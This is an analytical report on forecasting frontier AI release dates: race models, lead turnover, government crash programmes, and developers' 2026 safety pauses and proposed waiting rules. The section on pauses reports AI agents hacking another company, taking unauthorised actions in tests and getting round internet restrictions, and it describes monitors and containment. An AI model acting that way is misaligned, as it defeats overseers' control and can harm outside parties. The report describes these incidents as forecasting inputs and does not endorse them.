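Unlike patent-race models, AI race models assume that moving faster raises the risk of a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe caused by one developer ruins them all. Each developer gets the full benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger it adds, so it moves faster than the developers would choose as a group.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on this using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by at least

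N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The first term is larger than r alone because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger it causes. The second term is the gain from taking the market away from rivals: κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs the total is 8.3% a month, of which the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points.

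| Labs | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months |
| Four or five, racing | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |

Gan chose κ to reproduce the 18 months, so that figure is an input. The other rows depend heavily on that choice. If arriving early mattered half as much, three labs would take 29.4 months, longer than two labs take in the table. A forecaster who doesn't know κ can't say how long the period would last, even if she knows how many labs are racing.

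Each new lab in this model also brings its own chips, so the labs don't compete for a limited supply. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, rather than a share of a fixed total, labs may do less capability research as their number grows. However, Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

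A safety rule can bring the date forward in Gan's model. When every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which shortens the period to about 15.8 months by Gan's formula. They take the extra computing power from serving customers, because revenue doesn't affect their decisions in the model. Real developers need revenue, so their response would probably be much smaller.

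Publishing capability findings slows the race. If every lab shared its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Reinganum's copiers slow a race for a similar reason. A lab that published after a few months' delay would still have a head start, so some pressure to race would remain.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), shows how much time a single lab in the same scenario could gain by neglecting safety research. Extra computing power for safety delays new capabilities only if it is taken from capability research rather than from customers. Even then, the delay is less than proportional to the cut. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, and the lab's chips double every six months, so a lab that falls behind has more chips for the later stages. Halving capability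 research's share of computing power from 50% to 25% moves the end of the scenario from month 18 to month 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in chips, the delay would be 7.5 months.

By the same formula, doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% adds a delay of about 18 days if the whole increase is taken from capability research. A lab that skimped on safety research to beat a rival would therefore gain little time. However, a developer that must finish a four-week test before release can't shorten the test by reassigning chips.

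Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. The danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high they hold back, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At levels in between, either outcome can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

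Release dates depend heavily on whether the two firms race or keep capability level with safety. If safety advances half as fast as capability does in a race, a gain in capability that takes 12 months of racing takes 24 months when the firms keep level with safety. Where either outcome is possible, a forecaster who knows both firms' budgets and chips could still be wrong by a year if she misjudges what they expect of each other.

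Pacing can be better for both firms and still not happen. Starting level with safety, the firms do better by pacing together than by racing together if the annual risk of disaster from racing exceeds

(1 − safety's relative speed) × annual profit growth when both race

With a relative speed of one-half and profit growth of 4% a year, the threshold is 2% a year. Even above this threshold, each firm may race because it expects the other to. Secrecy makes this worse, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. AI developers already keep capable models unreleased for months.

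In the pacing outcome, a firm that is ahead may stop and wait while the follower continues at full speed. Something similar happened in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed the scaling of its models and Meta sped up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But Meta had good commercial reasons to catch up whether or not OpenAI was waiting for safety reasons.

### How often does the lead change?

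After its release in March 2023, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 led for a little over three months, the longest of any model since GPT-4.

These figures overstate the pace of competition between developers, partly because they seem to count models rather than companies. For example, in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1 follows its own o1-mini, and its o3-pro follows its o3.

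Many of the leads were also small. The best score has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, or about 1.9 points in seven weeks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in March 2025 with a score of 144.6 against 142.7, but their 90% intervals overlapped (142.6 to 147.3 and 140.9 to 143.7), so Gemini may not really have been better. Some of the other 16 changes in the lead could also be measurement error.

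Even real changes of leader don't require faster development. If four companies each release a new flagship every 28 weeks, evenly spaced, and each release takes the lead, the lead changes every seven weeks. If only one of those companies existed and it worked at the same pace, each of its flagships would lead for 28 weeks.

High turnover does show that the leaders have little time to spare. Gan's single-lab model represents a rival that could catch up as a 12-month limit on delays. The plans for a known safety technology use at most 5.5 months of that limit, so the rival doesn't constrain them. With a seven-week limit, it would, and the lab could cut its research share from 50% to no lower than about 38%.

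Releases also come in clusters. *Edition 12* (Patience, 2026) counts four frontier releases in one week of September 2026: Google's Gemini 3.8, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Google announced Gemini 3.8 the day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The companies may have been reacting to one another, but the timing alone does not show this.

Chance could explain why four companies released models within a week, depending on how often each company releases one. If each released a model at random every six weeks on average, all four releases would fall within the same seven days about once in six years. At one every four weeks, this would happen about once every 15 months. Google's release was its second version in under a month, so the shorter interval may be realistic. Companies can also move a launch by a few days to upstage a rival, which matters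 for forecasting the exact day but hardly affects forecasts of the month.

### Did competition shorten testing?

The clearest dated evidence is about a company's rules rather than the length of its tests. Anthropic had committed to stop developing a model if it was potentially dangerous, but in February 2026 it dropped that commitment for cases where a competitor had already released a similar model. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company admitted it risked falling behind its rivals if it kept too rigidly to the old approach. The change removed one possible cause of delay, but Anthropic still held Mythos back that spring and postponed its next pretraining run in November.

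There is less evidence about particular models. Second Thoughts mentions speculation that OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.5 without much polish. GPT-5.5 was also released sooner after the end of its training than GPT-4 was, but better tools and more experienced staff could explain that as easily as shorter tests could. To show that competition shortened a test, we would need to know how long the developer had planned to test and why it changed that plan.

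The US government has shortened a test period it requests from developers, which is different from developers cutting their own tests. Under an order of 2 June 2026, the government asks for access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that the figure was previously 90 days. If a developer could do nothing else during the review, the shorter period would bring its release forward by as much as 60 days. Because the review is voluntary and can overlap with other work, the release would probably move forward by much less.

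The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that later that month OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and postponed the wider release at the White House's request. The model was already finished, so OpenAI's training speed did not cause the delay.

Developers can also respond to a rival by releasing only part of what they have built. In the September cluster, Google released the general version of Gemini 3.8 to everyone but limited a version for finding software vulnerabilities to vetted users. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 alongside a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1. Splitting a release this way lets a company match a competitor's launch date without finishing every safeguard a full release would need. A forecast of the general release date would then come true before the public could use the model's most powerful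 abilities.

### Earlier releases without earlier training

A rival's launch can lead a company to release a finished model earlier without changing when its next model comes out. Suppose a company released a model in month 0 and plans two more for months 6 and 12, finishing the training of each two months before its release. In response to a rival's launch, it releases the first in month 5 instead. The training of the second is unaffected, so it still comes out in month 12. A forecaster who extrapolated the new five-month interval would expect the second model in month 10, when its training had only just finished.

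A company can't release a model before training it, so competition can at most remove the gap between the end of training and release. For a typical 2026 model that gap is one to four months, and essential work takes up some of it.

Competition can also delay a release, as when Meta postponed Avocado after it trailed rival models in internal tests. If a strong new model makes one company release a month early and another wait a month, the average effect is zero, so a study that compared only average release intervals would miss both reactions.

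Competition sometimes affects how developers train their models. If Epoch AI is right about GPT-5, competition led OpenAI to keep the model small and release it sooner. The early date would therefore not show that OpenAI could train large models faster.

After a rival launches a model, a forecaster should therefore find out whether the company's own next model has finished training and how it compares with the rival's. If it is finished and competitive, the forecaster should expect its release a few weeks earlier than before. If it is finished but clearly worse, a delay becomes more likely. If it is still in pretraining, there is little reason to change the forecast date.

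## Would a government-led project keep a different schedule?

If a government took over frontier AI development, it could bring a model's date forward by raising more money than any company, making suppliers serve it first, and putting every leading researcher to work on the same model. It would also have to get budgets through the legislature, follow purchasing rules, vet its staff, and persuade rival teams to cooperate, which would delay the model.

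### What would a national budget buy?

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates how large a training run the United States could carry out if it funded AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA's spending reached 0.8% of GDP during Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion a year. The estimate assumes that the government spends the larger sum every year for three years, then trains one model for 100 days on all the chips it has bought.

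| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money for chips | $244 billion a year for three years, less 20% for other costs | $586 billion |
| Better chips | A dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year | Equivalent to $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Speed | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, doubled by lower-precision arithmetic | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Training | 100 days at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

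Berg and Ho call this about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, but dividing 1.2 × 10²⁹ by 2.1 × 10²⁵ gives about 5,700. A ratio of about 10,000 fits a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the figure in their introduction.

This difference in compute changes how far ahead of trend the run would be. They expected it by the end of 2027, about two years early. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4, it reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029, which matches their two-year estimate. It reaches 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2029, which cuts the lead to a year and a half. At fivefold growth, compute reaches the smaller figure in December 2028, and the lead is only about a year.

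The budget may also be too generous, because 0.8% was the share for NASA as a whole. *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 paper by Levin and Maas on crash programmes for AI, puts the peak for Apollo alone at about 0.4%. Half the money would buy half the compute, which would shorten the lead by another six months at fourfold annual growth.

No three-year programme began in 2025, so none can finish by the end of 2027. One that began in January 2027 would still be buying chips at the end of 2029. Two more years of chip improvements would raise its training run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but on the fourfold trend a private company would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁹ by then. Companies now spend on a similar scale. OpenAI, for example, plans to spend $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, an average of $171 billion a year.

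Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the companies' chips, even without new money, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, about as much as a year of growth would add. But many of those chips now serve paying customers, so the project would have to cut those customers off or use less compute.

Electricity could limit a run at a single site. Berg and Ho calculate that a project with the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need 7.4 GW, slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. They think new gas plants already planned for 2027, with a total capacity of 8.8 GW, could supply it. But they assume that chips running at 40% utilisation draw 40% of their full power, when in fact chips still use a good deal of power while waiting for data. At full power, the same chips would need 18.5 GW. Chips of the kind at OpenAI's Abilene site would need about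 the same amount for the 1.2 × 10²⁹ run. The actual requirement is probably between 7.4 and 18.5 GW, so the planned gas plants might not be enough.

A government has ways around such a shortage. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can put its own orders ahead of other customers' and requisition power from existing plants. It could also spread the training run over several sites. But it can't do much to speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho note that a large jump in scale requires intermediate runs to find out what goes wrong, and they think this may be one reason GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

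### How long did the Manhattan Project and Apollo take?

The answer for the bomb depends heavily on the starting date.

| Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, August 1939 | First atomic test, July 1945 | 5 years 11 months |
| Decision on a full-scale effort, December 1941 | First atomic test, July 1945 | 3 years 7 months |
| Army sets up the Manhattan District, August 1942 | First atomic test, July 1945 | 2 years 11 months |
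| Kennedy asks Congress for a Moon landing, May 1961 | First landing, July 1969 | 8 years 2 months |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the Manhattan Project's slow start in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter, believed that the authorities had delayed the project by at least a year. A forecaster who counts from scientists' first warnings should therefore allow nearly six years for a similar project, rather than three.

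Even six years may be too short, because people remember these two projects for their success. Levin and Maas mention a less famous project, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993. It aimed to build what is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans in every field. DARPA misjudged how close this goal was, and the initiative did not reach it.

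Suppose governments attempt ten crash programmes. Nine start too early and fail, and one succeeds after three and a half years. Successful programmes therefore take three and a half years on average, but a new programme has only a 10% chance of finishing in that time.

Less urgent projects take longer. Levin and Maas give 13 years for the Human Genome Project, about ten for the Large Hadron Collider and 19 for LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. Including the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, the five projects took a median of ten years, and all succeeded.

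### When can a crash programme work?

Levin and Maas argue that money shortens a project only once researchers know how to divide up the remaining work. They call this the problem's "surface area". If the US government had spent 40% of GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to pay people to solve. By 1942 physicists could assign separate teams to tasks such as enriching uranium and designing explosive lenses. Levin and Maas use "runway" for the period in which a large engineering effort could finish the project within a few years.

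A simple formula shows why this matters:

new duration = old duration × (1 − p + p / k)

Here p is the share of the work that extra resources can speed up, and k is the factor by which resources increase. With ten times the resources, a five-year project takes 17 months if 80% of the work can be sped up, but 44 months if only 30% can.

Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a technology has reached its runway:

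- Researchers have broken the goal into sub-problems whose solutions would add up to it.
- They can estimate how much performance a given amount of computing power, data or time will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare discoveries.
- Teams can try several ways round each obstacle at once.
- Experiments give results quickly.
- Well-informed companies and governments change their behaviour, for example by seeking far more money.

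In 2020 the last sign pointed the other way, since no AI lab had multibillion-dollar annual funding. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had commitments of $900.9 billion. The second sign is less clear. Developers such as Meta fit scaling laws to their own models, but outsiders have too little data to predict from computing power when a capability will arrive. DARPA also believed it had a runway, so the spending shows only that investors believe one exists now.

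If the investors are right, a government would gain less by joining in, because companies are already making much of the effort that Levin and Maas expected only a state to make. Levin and Maas define a crash programme as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, more than private companies could afford. Ten times OpenAI's average planned spending would be $1.7 trillion a year, or about 5.6% of US GDP, which is 14 times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

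### What would merging the companies cost?

A merged team has more people to coordinate. In the earlier example based on Lee and colleagues' equation, merging two teams of 250 would save eight months, but merging three would save no time because the work of coordinating 750 people would cancel the benefit of having them.

Secrecy could also shrink the pool of talent. Aschenbrenner expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Participants in a forecasting workshop on government AI projects warned that military control might exclude foreign nationals, who make up a substantial part of the leading labs' staff. They also warned that employees might resign if the government nationalised their company.

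The merger itself takes time. Suppose that the companies would need D months to reach some capability on their own. The government takes s months to merge them, during which they work at a fraction f of their old pace, and the merged project then works k times as fast as they did. The total is

s + (D − f × s) / k

Suppose merging the companies takes a year, during which work goes at half pace, and the project then works 1.5 times as fast as the companies did separately. A goal that was 36 months away would then take 32 months, and one that was 18 months away would take 20. The merger makes no difference for a goal 24 months away, so on these numbers a government that wants a model the companies could finish in less than two years would get it sooner without a merger.

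A government in a hurry might complete the merger faster. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six RAND crisis exercises in which China launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants often favoured investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data for American companies, all of which can speed up development without a merger. Participants who saw a decisive advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes.

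### How likely is a government-led project?

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney) reports on a workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) held with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The question was whether a government-led project would build the first AI system to make leading teams' research on algorithms ten times as fast, assuming such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model.

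In the three-hour session, participants first gave private estimates, then saw one another's numbers and reasons under pseudonyms. The organisers showed them data on 35 past American innovations, and they revised their estimates after a discussion without having to agree. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, the full report, gives the share of government-led projects in each of the five reference classes:

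| Reference class | Government-led |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Historical AI developments | 23% |

With the classes weighted equally, the organisers' statistical tool gave 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. The panel's average median was lower, at 34%, with an average interval of 11% to 61%. Policy experts averaged 40% and forecasters 28%. The most likely form was a consortium of several labs, at 14%, followed by a contract with a single company, at 9%.

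The data and discussion changed few minds, since participants' first estimates explained 90% of the variation in their final ones. The interval is therefore a better guide than the 34% figure. The data also include only completed innovations, so they show who built successful technologies, not how often government projects succeed.

The workshop did not ask whether government control would speed up development. A forecaster who thinks it would bring the system forward by a year should make her average date about four months earlier, or one to seven months earlier across the panel's interval. For early dates, she should use a lower probability of government control, because four participants argued that if the system arrives within a few years, the government will probably have acted too slowly to build it.

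### Aschenbrenner's forecast and US policy in late 2026

Aschenbrenner was far more confident than the panel. He expected the project to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He also expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He didn't insist on nationalisation, and thought the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

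The US government's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, applies AI to science and does not try to train the next frontier model. In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects for it in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that US officials compare the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the mission's federal funding of just over $5 billion is about 2% of one year's spending in Berg and Ho's scenario.

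On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", whose heads include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its stated job is to coordinate federal agencies, companies and other groups. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026) notes that its oversight powers were still unclear. The force began work in mid-October with a 120-day clock and told labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Justice Department also has a task force, but National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its work as coordinating law enforcement and protecting American technology from misuse.

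None of these bodies has a mandate to build a frontier model. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article from early December, reported a voluntary accord with the companies but no new laws. Amodei suggested on 30 November that the government should be able to block training or releases. This power would not make a project government-led by the workshop's definition, because the company would keep the model. Aschenbrenner's forecast can still come true, since his window runs to the end of 2028, but neither the merger nor the money had appeared by December 2026.

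### From a finished model to government use

A government that has a model must still put it into service. The Pentagon buys most custom software through its Software Acquisition Pathway, introduced in 2020 to deliver software quickly in small increments. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the pathway's guidance is specific enough for AI. It takes a hypothetical military-target recommendation system that uses AI through the pathway's planning stage and compares it with conventional flight-planning software.

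The guidance gave explicit instructions on testing but only partial instructions on the other four areas, which were data, cybersecurity and traceability, human oversight, and maintenance after delivery. For example, it didn't fully specify when a decline in performance should lead to retraining, and it didn't require a record linking each release to the data and model behind it. Programme staff may have to consult about 20 documents and fill the gaps themselves, and different offices may fill them differently.

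This is weak evidence about schedules. Lugo and Davis invented both systems, one person made all the ratings, and they studied the wording of the guidance without measuring how long anything took. Gaps in guidance could delay an office that has to invent its own rules, or let another move faster than it should. These gaps matter less for general-purpose models that the Pentagon licenses from companies, such as those in its GenAI.mil service. For AI built into weapons or other mission systems, a forecaster should date military use separately from the completion of the model and give that date a wider range.

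## How do safety pauses and release rules change the dates?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped training models, or held back finished ones, for their own safety reasons. A forecast based only on chips and money can't account for these delays, because the developer already has both when it decides to wait.

### The pauses of 2026

| Developer and date | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length |
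|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | Access for chosen cybersecurity users | The model was too good at finding software flaws | About four months |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Research that met new security rules | To secure its systems after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face | Two weeks |
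| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | To meet higher standards of safety and security first | At least ten days |
| Anthropic, announced around the end of August | Some training of unreleased models | Other training | Its models had taken unauthorised actions in security tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | An agent in training had found a way round internet restrictions | Up to 11 days |
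| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access to GPT-6 Astra | Worse results in safety tests | No new date |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale work and product releases | To improve security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Access to models already released | To get better at detecting misuse | Open-ended |

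OpenAI described its summer measures in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is less certain because it comes from a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) covers Anthropic's summer pause, and Scientific American gives the reason for holding back Mythos.

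Some of these pause lengths are approximate. OpenAI's largest run was on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI didn't say when the hold began. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report that in September the company first stopped one training run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, so the wider pause may have lasted less than 11 days. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, which would allow a pause of up to four weeks. That date is probably a mistake, because OpenAI's detailed report puts the incident on 20 September.

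### Why the lengths don't add up

OpenAI's two-week pause, the ten known days of the hold on its largest run, and the 11-day pause in September add up to five weeks. Only the two-week pause could have directly delayed GPT-6 Astra, because the large run was for future versions of Astra and the September pause began after GPT-6 Astra's release. The total therefore doesn't show how late any one model was. OpenAI says it also delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened protections, but it hasn't said when it originally meant to release the model.

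Developers can use some of the waiting time to test methods for the next large run in small experiments, and they can put chips reserved for a postponed run to other work. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work will recover part of the six weeks, but far from all of it. If it recovered a third, the next model would be four weeks late. The chips that Anthropic expected from SpaceXAI in December could recover more time by shortening the run itself.

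A pause can also delay a model by longer than the pause itself. OpenAI said that it would never resume the run it stopped on 20 September. If that run had lasted 40 days, for example, and OpenAI had to repeat all of it, the delay would be 40 days plus the length of the pause. Work also resumes gradually. When OpenAI announced the end of its two-week pause, it still had to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems, and it was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

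Some safety measures slow development without any pause. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its most capable models when they use tools, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If half of the computing in a 90-day reinforcement-learning run needed monitoring, the total would rise by 10%, and the run would take 99 days on the same chips. Every later run would also take nine days longer unless the developer added chips or made the monitors use less computing power.

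Moving staff has a similar effect, though it is harder to measure in days. Nolan reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. Profile reports that it was transferring more than 100 further specialists in November. If these people would otherwise have worked on features for existing products, the moves may barely delay the next model.

### An expected delay of 17 days

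A forecaster who can't predict individual pauses can still allow for them:

expected delay = monthly chance of a pause × months of training × average length of a pause

For illustration, suppose that a run needs six months of training, each month has a 0.2 chance of a pause, and every pause lasts 14 days. The expected delay is 0.2 × 6 × 14, or about 17 days. If the months are independent and have at most one pause each, the possible delays are:

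| Pauses | Delay | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26% |
| One | 14 days | 39% |
| Two | 28 days | 25% |
| Three or more | 42 days or more | 10% |

The most likely result is slightly better than the average, but one run in ten finishes at least six weeks late. To be 90% sure of the date, a planner has to add four weeks to it.

Long delays are much more likely if pauses vary in length. Suppose that nine pauses in ten last a week and the tenth lasts 11 weeks. The average pause is still 14 days, so the expected delay is still 17 days. But the chance of a delay of 11 weeks or more rises from about one in 16,000 with 14-day pauses to about 11%. Varying the pause length is closer to the record for 2026, when delays ranged from less than two weeks to several months.

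The 0.2 is an assumption, but the year's events give a similar figure. From January to November, OpenAI and Anthropic announced four separate interruptions to training, if the hold on OpenAI's largest run counts as part of its first pause. Four interruptions in 22 company-months is a rate of 0.18 per company per month. All four came in July or later, and counting only from July raises the rate to 0.4 and doubles the expected delay to about 34 days. These two companies are in the sample because they announced pauses, so the rate for frontier developers in general is probably lower.

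Pauses may also come in clusters, because a company that finds one weakness looks for others. Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. Such a search could lead to another pause, but it could also prevent one.

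GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled and has no new release date, so including it in an average delay would require inventing a number. It is better to estimate the chance that a model is never released, and to calculate the delay only for models that are released.

### Waiting periods

A fixed rule would be easier to forecast than a company's decision to pause. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The most specific proposals so far concern how soon a new model may help build its successor.

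Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would give people time to study each model before it sped up work on the next.

The rule would not delay the release of the waiting model, which could go through its other tests in the meantime. It would delay the successor, usually by less than the waiting period, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes them k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days costs

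delay = w × (1 − 1/k)

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| Old model can't do the work at all | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The delay is therefore small while AI gives researchers modest help, and it grows as they come to depend on AI. If AI could one day build its successor within hours, a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit a developer to four to six generations a year. But it wouldn't limit how much more capable each generation was, so a capability forecast would still need to estimate that gain.

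The formula also assumes that little capability research is done under the exemption for safety work. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt, and that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days.

### Limits on capability

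OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of rule on 22 November. Developers would agree not to pass certain capability limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. According to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, Altman supports the idea.

The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower is better. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, and the figures below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The last column assumes natural logarithms and converts them back to perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as unsure.

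| Log-perplexity | Model or capability | Equivalent number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 2.7 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning | 2.5 |
| About 0.76 | Answers to open mathematical problems | 2.1 |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further capabilities expected, nature unknown | 2.0 |

The last row is a prediction, and Exame stresses that it isn't the limit Pachocki wants the industry to adopt. He hasn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Extrapolating from the earlier models would also be risky, because OpenAI says its improvement on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026.

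A developer could go past such a limit only once its methods were good enough to produce the more capable model and safety researchers had reached an agreed milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If the methods have a 70% chance of being ready by the end of 2027, the milestone has a 40% chance of being reached by then, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 28%. Pachocki doubts that safety work will keep up if AI produces a surge of advances in pretraining, which he thinks could begin in 2027. If he is right, the safety milestone will determine the date, and forecasters have almost no record of how long that sort of research takes.

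Perplexity also has weaknesses as a basis for a rule. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists several that Pachocki acknowledges. For example, developers test their models on different data, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so an outsider can't reproduce them. A company that had reached a limit based on perplexity alone could keep releasing better models through post-training. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

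### Conditions set by governments

Government rules could delay a model at several points, but few of the rules in force or under discussion specify a number of days. In the United States, the 30-day early access that the government requests is voluntary. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the department cited undefined national security concerns. An outsider could hardly have predicted that order from a published rule. The order also shows that anyone forecasting a "general release" has to specify whether the model must be available abroad, and for how long.

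In the European Union, the clearest figure is still the 20 business days that the code of practice gives outside evaluators. The AI Act places duties on developers of the largest models but doesn't require them to get a licence before release.

The American proposals differ greatly in how often they would stop a model. In June, Amodei suggested a system like aircraft certification, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). Independent testers would examine every model above a certain level of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. His November proposal also covers training, WSOC-TV reports.

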